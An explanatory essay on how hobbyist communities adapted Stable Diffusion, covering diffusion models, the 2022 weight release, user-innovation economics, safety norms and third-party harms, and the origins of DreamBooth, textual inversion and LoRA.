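# How hobbyist communities improve open AI models, and how their safety norms form or fail

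## What are hobbyist model communities, and what do they start from?

A hobbyist model community is a loose group of people, mostly unpaid, who change an AI model that somebody else trained, build tools around it and share the results. The best-known ones formed around Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, after the start-up Stability AI published it in August 2022. Members seldom train a large model from scratch. They start from a base model, which a company or laboratory has trained that way and others can build on. How much they can do with it depends on how it works and how much of it the maker releases.

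### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of model that learns by cleaning up damaged pictures. During training, the software adds a random amount of random noise to an image, and a neural network predicts that noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. Training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce this error, and repeats the process over a huge collection of images. Afterward, the network can estimate the noise in almost any picture, including one that is pure noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats until an image appears.

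Early diffusion models needed a lot of computing power because the network had to process every pixel at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest earlier models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre processor, and argued that much of this computation went into detail that people cannot see. They trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent" version) and expand it again with little visible loss. Diffusion then happens on the small grid. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, which is a large part of why the model could run on a home computer.

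The engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and writes software for running them, described the whole sequence on release day in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022). A text encoder first turns the prompt into a table of numbers. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained and published earlier on, and Stable Diffusion's makers used it unchanged. The program then fills the 64-by-64 grid with random values, which it derives from a "seed" number, so that the same seed and settings give the same picture again. Next the denoising network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

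prediction used = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale, g, is 7.5 by default. Raising it makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but makes the results less varied. A small algorithm called a scheduler uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid. This loop runs for about 50 rounds, and then the second half of the autoencoder expands the grid into an image. With only 15 rounds, the test picture of an astronaut on a horse had a faulty suit and a misshapen horse.

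The text encoder, denoising network, autoencoder and scheduler sit in separate folders, and a user can replace one without changing the others. The Hugging Face post includes an example that uses a different scheduler, developed by Katherine Crowson. Someone with a better idea for one part does not have to pay to retrain the rest.

### What it means to publish the weights

A published model is mostly a file of weights, plus a short configuration file that describes the network's structure. Anyone who has these files can run the model offline, inspect it and change it without asking permission. The publisher cannot recall the copies or see what people make with them.

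The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few dozen drawings in one style. Fine-tuning can produce a new checkpoint, which is a complete saved model that runs by itself, or an adapter, which is a small file that changes what a base model produces and does nothing without it. LoRA is the most familiar kind of adapter; ControlNet, a related add-on, makes the model follow a sketch or a pose. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. So the typical hobbyist product is an adapter for somebody else's base model. Hobbyists can work independently of the companies once a model's weights are released, but a company or laboratory must first decide to release them.

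Publishing weights also does not make a model "open source" in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data as well. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Stable Diffusion's makers said what they had trained it on, and outsiders could search the images.

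### The release of August 2022

Stable Diffusion came out of a university laboratory, two companies and some volunteer groups. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work, which extended the latent diffusion method described above. Stability AI supplied the computing cluster. The open research communities EleutherAI and LAION also helped. LAION is a German non-profit that compiles lists of captioned images from the web.

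Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's collections. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which Rombach and Esser wrote for CompVis, the Munich group, training began on the English-captioned part of a collection of about five billion images and then moved to subsets filtered for resolution and visual appeal. The filter for visual appeal drew on ratings by the model's early testers, so users helped shape the model before its public release. The card also warns that the collection contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without extra safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2023 researchers discovered child sexual abuse images, hundreds of them, in a public dataset from which Stable Diffusion and other popular models had learned.

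The often-repeated cost of training Stable Diffusion is uncertain. Rombach and Esser report that training used 256 A100 processors, Nvidia's data-centre chip at the time, for a total of 150,000 processor-hours, or a little over three weeks of continuous running. The 4,000 A100s mentioned in the launch announcement are the whole cluster. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the market price of the 150,000 hours at about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, attributes to Mostaque a figure of around $300,000. Both figures cover only computing and exclude salaries, the cost of making the dataset, and the cost of CLIP, which OpenAI had already paid.

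Most hobbyists could not have afforded either sum in 2022, though a modest company could, and the cost fell fast. By May 2023, Clark reports, the start-up Mosaic could train a comparable model for under $50,000. *Stretching Each Dollar* later reported training a competitive one for $1,890 and estimated that this was 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion. That ratio implies a cost of about $220,000 for the original, which is below both of Mostaque's figures. An enthusiast can now afford to train a decent small image model from scratch, but in 2022 hobbyists relied on released weights that they could not have made themselves.

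A good gaming computer, preferably one with an Nvidia card, was enough to run Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first announced that the model needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per picture. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gives 6.9 gigabytes, and The Decoder soon reported that 5.1 was enough.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two steps. Around 10 August 2022, the code went up on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and Kirn (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* that academic researchers could now get access. Just over a thousand researchers had access in this first stage, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The weights became public on 22 August. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion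 is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing."

### The alternative: pictures from a company's server

DALL·E 2 was the obvious comparison that summer, and The Decoder considered it the better model, but nobody outside OpenAI held its weights. Users typed prompts into a web page, and OpenAI's computers generated the images. OpenAI widened access in stages, from 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring to a paid beta in July, and dropped the waiting list in September. Under the terms in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free prompts in the first month and 15 in each month after that, and could buy another 115 for $15. OpenAI refused uploads containing realistic faces, blocked violent, adult and political content, and used both automated and human monitoring to detect misuse.

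The two companies' usage figures give some sense of how the terms affected people's habits. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that over 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day, or one or two each. Stability AI reported 1.7 million images a day from about 10,000 testers, or roughly 170 each. Both companies reported their own numbers, and the testers were surely keener than the average DALL·E user. Still, paying per prompt gives people a reason to stop early, and tinkering takes many failed attempts.

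Google withheld more with Imagen, the model presented by Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Human raters preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2, but the team released neither code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of harassment and misinformation, the model's reliance on uncurated web data, and its tendency to reproduce social stereotypes. They did publish the method, and Stable Diffusion's makers took from it the idea of using a ready-made text encoder. A competent laboratory could learn from the paper, but an amateur with a gaming card could do very little until model weights were published.

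### Who takes part, and where

The communities are older than Stable Diffusion. Wagner and Cetinic write that after OpenAI showed the first DALL·E in 2021, enthusiasts tried to build something similar and shared early versions on social media and on Discord, a chat service where anyone can set up a server on a topic. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes the division of labour in this scene, from "innovators" who introduce new techniques to the enthusiasts, hobbyists and artists who make pictures with them, though people move between the roles.

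Hobbyists share code on GitHub and weights on model hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai. They get quick help on Discord and hold longer discussions on forums such as Reddit's r/StableDiffusion. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorted 810 conversations about AI in online creative communities and found that they were most often about getting the tools to work. Questions about what models can do and why came second, at 15.4%. One poster had noticed that photographs carry hidden data about the camera, and asked whether anyone had tried training a LoRA on it.

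Download records give a rough picture of who these people are. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual accounts with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Universities held steady at around 9%, and volunteer organisations rose from zero to nearly 10%. These figures cover every type of model, and they measure popularity rather than who did the work. They also don't show what the owners of unaffiliated accounts do for a living.

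"Hobbyist" is a loose label. For *Promptify* (2023), researchers interviewed six regular posters on r/StableDiffusion: two professional digital artists, two hobbyists and two novices. All six ran the same volunteer-made interface on their own graphics cards. Six people are too few to show proportions, but the same mixture appears elsewhere. One developer interviewed for *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reported fine-tuning image models both privately and in industry. Crowson, whose scheduler appears above, was Stability AI's lead developer for generative AI by the time of the launch. Rombach and Esser, academics by training, went on to work at Stability AI and in 2024 founded Black Forest Labs with their co-author Andreas Blattmann. Its Flux models became another base that people built on. The word "hobbyist" works best as a name for anyone who chooses to work on a model they did not train,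 including students, employees in their free time and future founders.

### Norms, other limits, and who gets hurt

People in these communities face several kinds of limits on harmful use, and it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. Suppose a man trains an adapter on photographs of a former colleague and uses it to make sexual pictures of her.

If a law forbids this, police and courts can act whether or not he has agreed to anything. A licence term is a condition on his permission to use the model. Stable Diffusion's licence bars deliberately harmful output and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the same restrictions, but somebody has to enforce it. A site rule allows a model host to delete the adapter and close his account, but has no force on other sites. A technical safeguard is software that makes this harder. Stable Diffusion's release included an image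 classifier, switched on by default, that blacks out images it classifies as sexual. It works without anyone's agreement, but only while it is running.

A safety norm is a shared expectation about harmful use or unsafe practice that members follow and press others to follow. In this case, the man would ask for help on a Discord server and the regulars would refuse, tell him why, and think less of anyone who did help. Norms and the other limits influence each other, since a site's moderators may write down what members already expect, or members may come to take a licence seriously. But good behaviour alone is weak evidence of a norm, because if most people leave a filter on, they may never have looked for the switch. A request doesn't create a norm either. Stability AI wrote that it hoped everyone would use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner", but this became a norm only to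 the extent that users began to hold each other to it.

It also matters whom a limit protects. Some harms fall on the person using the tool, such as a virus in a downloaded file or an obscene picture in reply to an innocent prompt. Others fall on a third party who never used the software, like the colleague in the example. Stability AI described its classifier as removing outputs that "may not be desired by the model user", which protects the user, while OpenAI's refusal of realistic faces protected third parties. Rombach and Esser's list of misuses in the model card includes both kinds of harm, such as impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to viewers who did not agree to see it.

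Sexual images made of third parties without their consent overwhelmingly depict women and girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates. A user who gets a virus has every reason to warn the forum and change the tool. A classmate depicted in a fake nude has no account there and may not learn that the picture exists, so any pressure on her behalf has to come from members who lose nothing by staying silent.

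## Why can users improve a product faster than its maker?

Researchers on user innovation say the same self-interest that leads a user to warn the forum about a virus also drives many useful inventions. User innovation happens when people develop a product because they want to use it, not sell it. Research on it began decades before Stable Diffusion, and much of it comes from Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, and his co-authors.

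In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel distinguishes users, who expect to benefit from using a product, from manufacturers, who expect to benefit from selling it. A company can be both. Boeing sells aircraft but uses machine tools, so it innovates as a user when its engineers build a better metal-forming machine for their own factory.

### Needs that are hard to explain

Most users invent nothing. Those who do tend to be what von Hippel calls lead users, people who run into a need months or years before most of the market and expect to gain a lot from solving it. They differ from early adopters because nobody is selling a product that meets their need yet.

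One of his examples is high-performance windsurfing. In 1978 a group of friends in Hawaii were competing to jump higher off the waves, but riders kept coming off their boards in mid-air and getting hurt. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered a small experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two, others in the group had fitted straps to their own boards. They didn't have to wait for a manufacturer to hear about the problem, decide whether enough customers shared it, and schedule a new product.

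Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is hard to move from where it arose to where someone else could use it. Knowledge of a need is often sticky. A comic artist, for example, may find that her image model keeps changing her heroine's face from one panel to the next. To get a company to fix this, she would have to explain which changes bother her, and the company would have to find out how many customers agree. If she can program a little, she can try a fix that evening and see at once whether it works.

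Manufacturers have sticky information too, about materials and methods, so they more often improve a product along lines that everybody already understands, while users more often come up with new functions. Hiring a manufacturer to make a one-off doesn't fully solve the user's problem, because the two want different things. In von Hippel's example, a mountaineer wants a boot that suits his exact climbing technique, but the bootmaker would rather use the materials and processes it already has.

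Von Hippel's *Horizontal innovation networks* (2007) collects studies of who invented what. Users developed 82% of 44 major improvements to scientific instruments. But manufacturers developed all six engineering plastics in one study and all 16 plastics additives in another. He explains that plastics manufacturers didn't need hard-to-transfer knowledge from users, because they could be sure that buyers wanted a cheaper or stronger material. If the same pattern holds for AI models, we would expect companies to lead on general quality, which everybody wants, and hobbyists to lead on unusual functions that a few people want badly.

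Estimates of how many users innovate depend heavily on who is surveyed. Surveys of particular products found that between 10% and nearly 40% of respondents had developed or modified something, but several of these samples consisted of expert users, club members or people at a specialist conference. *The User Innovation Paradigm* (Gambardella, Raasch and von Hippel, 2017) cites national surveys in which the share was lower but still amounted to millions of people: 6.1% of adults in the United Kingdom, 5.2% in the United States and 3.7% in Japan.

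### Why give the solution away?

A fix that stays on the artist's computer helps only her. Von Hippel says that innovators "freely reveal" a design when they give up exclusive rights to it and let anyone have the information. Open-source programmers keep their copyright and use it to set licence terms, but the economic effect is similar. Economists found free revealing puzzling, because a solution that other people value ought to be worth selling or keeping secret.

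Part of von Hippel's answer is that innovators have trouble selling their innovations or keeping them secret. Patents are costly, and managers in most industries consider them weak protection. One study of 100 American firms found that details of a new product or process generally got out within about a year. Often several people know much the same thing, and the one with the least to lose by revealing it determines how long it stays secret.

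Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh's private-collective model helps explain why users share their improvements. A freely shared design is a public good, but they argue that contributors get rewards that free riders don't. The tool fits the contributor's own problem better than anyone else's. Writing it was enjoyable or taught the contributor something, and it may impress peers or a future employer. These rewards give people a reason to contribute, even though the usual theory of collective action predicts that they will wait for others to supply public goods and then use them for free. Once the tool is written, publishing it takes little extra effort, so even a small benefit can justify it, and occasionally a stranger sends back an improvement.

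Surveys of programmers fit this account reasonably well. In one, 59% of contributors to open-source projects named their own use of the software as one of their three main reasons for contributing. Competition weakens the incentive to share. Australian libraries, which serve separate groups of readers and hardly compete, shared 22 of the 39 changes they made to their catalogue software. They did not share the rest because they had no convenient place to post them or assumed that nobody would care.

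Designs can also fail to spread even when their inventors are willing to share them. Gambardella and colleagues cite surveys in which 66% of innovating consumers in Canada and 44% in Finland would share their innovations with everyone for free. Yet in the three national surveys above, only 5% to 17% of consumers' innovations had reached other users or a company that sold them. Von Hippel's *Free Innovation* (2016) gives a plausible reason: people who give a design away gain little from the work of spreading it. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai do much of that work, which may be one reason image-model add-ons spread so much further than home-made kitchen tools.

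### Who can afford a design?

Self-interest explains a small fix, but not something like an operating system, which no single user could justify writing. Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, worked out when each of three arrangements can pay for a design: a single user, a producer who sells to many users, and an open collaboration whose members share the work and publish the results. Their rule is that an arrangement is viable only if every contributor it needs expects to come out ahead:

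value to the contributor > design cost + communication cost + production cost + transaction cost

Design cost is the cost of working out what a product should do and how. Communication cost is the cost of passing design information between people in different organisations. Production cost is close to zero for software, because a copy of the design is the product. Transaction cost is the cost of securing rights, writing contracts and collecting money, which volunteers largely avoid. Baldwin and von Hippel first set production and transaction costs aside, which simplifies the conditions.

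For a single user, an innovation is worthwhile if designing it costs less than the design is worth to that user. The user has no communication cost, because they are both the inventor and the customer.

A producer's sales revenue must exceed the combined cost of designing the product and communicating with buyers. A producer can afford much bigger designs than any one user, but it has to find out what buyers want and tell them the product exists.

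Each member of an open collaboration builds the part that is worth building for its own sake. Sharing that part makes sense if the value the member expects from the others exceeds the cost of communicating with them. This expected value is each other member's probability of responding times the fraction of the missing work they could supply, summed over those members and multiplied by the value of the missing work. A second condition limits the size of the whole project, because the members' combined design costs must be less than the combined value they place on their own parts. With N members, this limit is N times as high as for an average user working alone.

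In an example with invented numbers, 20 comic artists want a tool that keeps characters consistent. The tool has 20 separate parts, such as one for faces and one for hands. Each part takes $1,000 worth of time to design, so the whole tool costs $20,000. Each artist values the part she cares about most at $1,200 and the other 19 at $800 in total.

- **One artist alone:** the whole tool is worth $2,000 to her and costs $20,000. She builds her own part and stops.
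- **A company:** it could sell 1,000 copies at $15, for $15,000. Design costs $20,000, and market research and advertising cost another $4,000, so it stays out. With 2,000 buyers it would take in $30,000 and go ahead.
- **The artists together:** sharing costs each of them $100 in time, and each of the other 19 has a 50% chance of sharing her part in return. The expected gain is 19 × 0.5 × 1/19 × $800 = $400, so sharing pays. It would still pay if the chance were anything above one in eight.

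If sharing cost $500 instead of $100, every artist would keep her part to herself and the tool would never exist, even though design costs were the same. This is why Baldwin and von Hippel emphasize the internet so heavily, since it lowers the cost of sharing.

The example also depends on the tool being modular. Baldwin and von Hippel call a design modular if people can change one part without having to change the others. If the work were a single $20,000 job that couldn't be divided, the artists couldn't take it on, however easily they could communicate. The original designer doesn't have to plan every module in advance, but can build a small working core with clear connections. Strangers can later attach parts that the designer never thought of, as happened with Linux and the IBM PC. Stable Diffusion's separate folders were modules, and adapters are too.

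Free riders do little damage in the model. Keeping them out would make communication harder and drive away possible contributors, so projects usually don't exclude them. People who don't need the tool may also join for fun, learning or reputation, if these are worth more to them than the time they spend. Their participation raises the limit on size further.

Baldwin and von Hippel expect producers and users to divide the work of innovation more often than they expect one to displace the other. A producer makes the large component that can't be split, and users make the many small ones around it, as when a games company builds an engine and players write modifications for it. The same division applies to a base model and its add-ons. In this account, hobbyists can develop the small parts quickly because someone else has paid for the large one.

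### Fifty years of whitewater kayaks

The model describes when users can afford to innovate, but not how well they do it. Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen (2011) made what they describe as the first attempt to measure that in *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency*. They chose whitewater kayaking because its history was unusually well documented.

To find the important innovations, the researchers searched the American Whitewater Affiliation's magazines and other material back to 1955 for equipment described as interesting, important or significant, which gave 128 candidates. They removed the purely decorative ones. Then a historian, a documentary filmmaker and two champion kayakers who had founded kayak companies added and removed items, which produced a final list of 108 innovations.

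Costs were harder to measure. The researchers surveyed 201 kayakers who had built or modified equipment, asked how much money and time they spent on it each year, and priced the time at the US minimum wage. They then multiplied the average by the estimated number of innovating kayakers in each period. For producers, they asked managers and the historians about spending on labour and materials for design, prototypes and testing. Both estimates include failed attempts. The table gives the results in 2012 dollars. "Squirt boats" were low-floating kayaks that paddlers could push underwater. The squirt boat period overlaps with the one before it.

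| Period | Innovations by users | Innovations by producers | Users' direct cost per innovation | Producers' direct cost per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1973 | 50 | 0 | $1.8 million | $10.1 million spent, none developed |
| 1974–2000 | 30 | 10 | $6.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 1980–1990 (squirt boats) | 14 | 0 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million spent, none developed |
| 2000–2010 | 0 | 4 | $60 million spent, none developed | $3.1 million |
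| Whole history | 94 | 14 | $3.9 million | $6.1 million |

Users developed 87% of the important kayaking innovations, at 64% of producers' cost per innovation. The study's main result, that users were about three times as efficient as producers, depends on two cost adjustments. Hienerth and colleagues added 25% to producers' costs for overheads such as rent and management. They also cut users' costs by 35%, because kayakers attributed about that share of their motivation to enjoyment, learning and helping others. The researchers treated this as a benefit that users had bought for themselves. The adjusted costs were $7.6 million for producers and $2.4 million for users.

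The overhead adjustment seems fair, though the 25% is a guess. The other adjustment is more debatable. It makes sense if the question is whether innovating was worthwhile for the kayakers, but enjoying the work didn't reduce the hours they spent on it. Valuing time at the minimum wage probably also understates what the early innovators' time was worth, since many were engineers. On the other hand, keen kayakers were more likely to answer the survey, which would make users look more expensive than they were.

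Timing matters more than either adjustment. Both groups produced important innovations only in 1974–2000, when their direct costs were about equal. In the last decade users spent $60 million and developed nothing that made the list. Hienerth and colleagues explain this sequence by how the field changes. At first, easy improvements are plentiful and the market is too small and unpredictable to interest a company. Later the easy ideas are "mined out", demand is clearer, and producers move in. The only other study they know of that traced both groups over time, on two kinds of instrument for surface chemistry, found the same order. So part of the users' advantage is that they arrived first and took the ideas that were cheap to develop. The material also mattered. When manufacturers switched from fibreglass to moulded plastic, kayaks became much harder to modify at home, and a smaller share of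 paddlers innovated.

Hienerth and colleagues suspect a further cause, which they call efficiencies of scope. A company's few specialists tend to try the kinds of solutions they know, while a group of thousands of users with different backgrounds is more likely to include someone who already knows one that works. The researchers cite problem-solving contests in which winners often used expertise that nobody would have thought relevant. They acknowledge that they had no data to test this explanation on kayaks.

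Evidence from one sport can show that thousands of uncoordinated amateurs can match or beat professional developers on cost, but not how often this happens or whether it happens with AI models, where a prototype may be a small file or a training run costing millions. The study also measured cost rather than speed. Users as a group spent over four times as much as producers, and a company willing to spend that much might have moved faster too.

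### Volunteers who choose their own tasks

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because it is sometimes cheaper for a manager to assign work than to buy every task on a market. In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler added peer production as a third way to organize work, in which volunteers work together on tasks they choose themselves and share the result openly.

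His main argument is that volunteers know more about their own talent, mood and interests than anyone who might hire them, and can act on that knowledge directly. A manager has to guess who would be good at a job, and in a market somebody has to describe the job precisely enough to price it. Both are difficult for creative work, because these qualities vary so much and are hard to write into a contract. Volunteers can also try anything in the project, whereas a manager can assign only the firm's own staff to the firm's own materials. This freedom is worth more when the pool of people and material is larger. People do misjudge their own abilities, so a project needs some way to catch bad contributions, such as review by other members.

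Benkler's conditions overlap with Baldwin and von Hippel's. The work must be modular, and many of the modules must be small enough that someone with a spare half hour can do something useful. In one of his examples, volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars for NASA. Combining the pieces must also take little effort, or the gains from dividing the work disappear. If any of these conditions fails, a firm or a market will probably do better. This is a problem for safety because volunteers who choose their own tasks will leave a job undone if none of them wants it, and checking how a popular tool might hurt strangers is not an attractive job.

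### What about people outside the community?

Suppose the artists' tool also makes it easier to fake pictures of real people, and that this does $30,000 of harm (another invented number) to people who never use it. If all 20 artists contribute, they gain $40,000 and spend $22,000 on design and communication, for a net gain of $18,000. After subtracting the harm, the overall result is a $12,000 loss. The project still meets every condition in Baldwin and von Hippel's model, because the model leaves out losses to people who don't contribute. It includes safety regulation only as a cost that makes fewer innovations viable.

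Baldwin and von Hippel set out to predict which innovations will happen, not which ones should. One would expect research on social welfare to cover harm to other people. Von Hippel reports that he and Joachim Henkel found that freely revealed user innovations very probably increase welfare, compared with a world in which only manufacturers innovate. Gambardella and colleagues define welfare as companies' profits, plus what consumers gain, plus a "tinkering surplus" that users get from innovating. The side effects they emphasise are benefits that companies can't capture. Torrance and von Hippel (2015), in *The Right to Innovate*, argue that US law strongly protects people's freedom to innovate and to tell others how, and they see regulation chiefly as a burden on that freedom. This focus on benefits is reasonable for kayaks, because the person most likely to get hurt is the user.

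Some research does cover harmful user innovation. *Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, conference paper 2006, journal article 2008) introduced the term "outlaw user" for someone who ignores or opposes the limits that suppliers, technical standards or the law place on a product. Flowers describes people who modify products against the maker's wishes, people who share copyrighted files or build the software for it, and people who break into computers. Only the last group mainly harms bystanders, and his case study of it is about companies that borrowed the intruders' methods, such as Sony BMG, which sold music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers. He also mentions unofficial modifications that undressed video-game characters, but treats them as a problem for the games companies. He focuses mainly on how firms can respond to outlaw innovations and profit from them.

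*Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) surveyed two communities that modified Microsoft's Xbox games console and received 2,256 responses. About a fifth came from people who had written or changed software. Fun and intellectual stimulation were important motives for this group. Most respondents wanted their console to do more, though running pirated games was also a motive. The harm the paper considers is again harm to the manufacturer.

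They also describe an earlier study by Ethan Mollick that bears more directly on safety norms. In four underground communities, Mollick found skilled innovators who mostly wanted to explore, and a larger following who used their tools without much understanding, often for piracy. The innovators allowed this because an audience brought them attention and satisfaction. These are private rewards in the private-collective model, and innovators get them whether the audience uses the tool for good or harm. Reputation could also discourage harm, if a community thought less of people who released harmful tools. In Baldwin and von Hippel's terms, that disapproval would be a cost to the contributor, so a safety norm could make some harmful projects not worth the trouble.

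Legal scholars and economists who consider harm to outsiders have mostly studied innovation or products in general. *Antisocial Innovation*, a law article, classifies the harms of new technology, including harms to privacy, and argues that patent and competition law should stop presuming that all innovation is good for society. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, review research on products that leave non-users worse off and add survey evidence from 25 product markets. They distinguish harms that a person can reduce by becoming a user from harms, like pollution, that becoming a user doesn't reduce. A woman whose former colleague trains an adapter on her photographs suffers the second kind of harm, because installing the same software wouldn't protect her.

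## How did LoRA, ControlNet and the shared interfaces come about?

Paid researchers at companies and universities invented most of the methods that made Stable Diffusion so adaptable. Outsiders adapted those methods to Stable Diffusion, and volunteers built interfaces that let people who can't program use them. ControlNet is a partial exception because its inventors built it for Stable Diffusion and released it ready to run, so volunteers only had to make it more convenient.

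### Teaching a model one particular cat

No written description is exact enough to make a model produce one particular cat in picture after picture. In August 2022 two research teams published ways to teach a model a specific subject from three to five photographs.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, called their method textual inversion. A text encoder begins by looking up each word of the prompt in a table, which gives a list of numbers for that word, called its embedding. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, written S*, and searches for the embedding that best describes the photographs. It does this by ordinary diffusion training with prompts such as "a photo of S*", except that only the embedding of S* changes:

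v* = the embedding v that minimises the average of (actual noise − noise predicted with v in the prompt)²

The team, from Tel Aviv University and Nvidia, ran 5,000 of these steps on two data-centre processors. Afterwards a user can write "an oil painting of S*" or put two invented words in one prompt. In Stable Diffusion an embedding is 768 numbers, so a single learned word fits in a file of about three kilobytes. The weakness is that the model itself doesn't change, so the new word can only refer to something the model could already draw.

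Gal and colleagues could do this work because Rombach's group had already published the weights of an earlier latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters. So researchers were using open weights before Stable Diffusion came out.

The other method, DreamBooth (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), came from Google Research and Boston University. The team fine-tuned the whole model and captioned every photograph with a rare identifier and an ordinary noun, such as "a [V] dog". The noun lets the model use what it has learned about dogs in general, including how they look from behind. The identifier has to mean almost nothing to the model beforehand. Words like "special" already have meanings, and a random string like "xxy5syt00" may break up into single letters, which also have strong associations. So the team searched the text encoder's vocabulary for short, rarely used fragments.

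Training every layer on five pictures causes trouble. The model may start to draw every dog as this dog, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, or it may repeat the poses in the photographs. Their remedy was to have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs first, and then to train on both sets at once:

loss = error on the subject's photographs + λ × error on the model's own pictures of the class

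λ sets the weight of the second part, and a value of 1 worked well. About 1,000 training steps were enough, which took five minutes on an A100. When people compared the Stable Diffusion versions of DreamBooth and textual inversion, 68% of their answers favoured DreamBooth for likeness to the subject and 22% favoured textual inversion. For following the prompt, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% favoured textual inversion.

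### Fifteen days

DreamBooth first used Imagen, a model Google had not released, so nobody outside Google could run the method as published. But the paper explained the method in full, and Stable Diffusion's weights were public. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, a GitHub user named XavierXiao opened a repository for a Stable Diffusion version on 6 September 2022, 15 days after the weights came out and less than two weeks after the paper. The working code may have come slightly later, since a repository can be nearly empty on its first day, but Xiao was posting improvements by 20 September.

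Xiao made the first adaptation of DreamBooth quickly, partly by starting from the textual inversion team's published code and changing as little of it as possible. The idea and the model also came from other people. Xiao's research training helped too. The GitHub profile lists an affiliation with the University of Chicago and includes the official code for a paper at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference.

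Volunteers made DreamBooth usable. A user called JoePenna published a variant which Ecosyste.ms describes as having "tweaks focused on training faces, objects, and styles", with guides for running it on a home computer or a rented one. Ruiz and colleagues had tested DreamBooth on 21 objects and nine pets or other live subjects, and within months volunteers were tuning it for faces. By 7 November, the *Extensions index* of the most popular volunteer interface listed a DreamBooth add-on by d8ahazard. The add-on was based on another volunteer's version, was adapted to graphics cards with less memory, and put the whole procedure in a tab of the interface.

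### LoRA stores only the change

DreamBooth produced a complete checkpoint for each new subject. *Introducing LoRA*, by the model-hosting company Replicate, put the size of each checkpoint at several gigabytes. Someone who wanted to try 20 characters made by 20 strangers had to download 20 nearly identical models.

Simo Ryu, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as cloneofsimo, gave this as the reason for trying something else. Ryu's explanation is in *Low-rank Adaptation for Fast Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2022), the page that introduces the code. Ryu used low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had introduced for language models in a 2021 paper, as Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* notes.

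A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with a slightly different matrix, and one can always write the new matrix as the old one plus a change, ΔW. That change has as many numbers as W itself. LoRA freezes W and insists that the change be the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αΔW, where ΔW = ABᵀ

If W has n rows and m columns, then A has n rows and d columns, and B has m rows and d columns. The person training the LoRA chooses d, which is called the rank. The superscript T means that B is transposed, with its rows turned into columns, so that the product has the same shape as W. The multiplier α sets the strength of the adaptation. At 0 the user gets the original model, and at 1 the fully adapted one. Ryu found that values slightly above 1 can also work.

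Stable Diffusion's text encoder contains 768 by 768 matrices, each with 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, A and B have 768 × 4 = 3,072 numbers each, so training adjusts 6,144 numbers per matrix, or about 1% as many. The example command in Ryu's instructions uses rank 1, which reduces that to 1,536.

A low rank restricts the changes LoRA can make. At rank 1, every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row, so the change is a single pattern applied more strongly in some places than in others. Rank 4 allows four such patterns, which is enough surprisingly often. The usual explanation is that large models have far more parameters than they need, so a useful adjustment lies in a small part of the space of possible ones. It also seems to help that the model can already draw faces and only has to learn one more.

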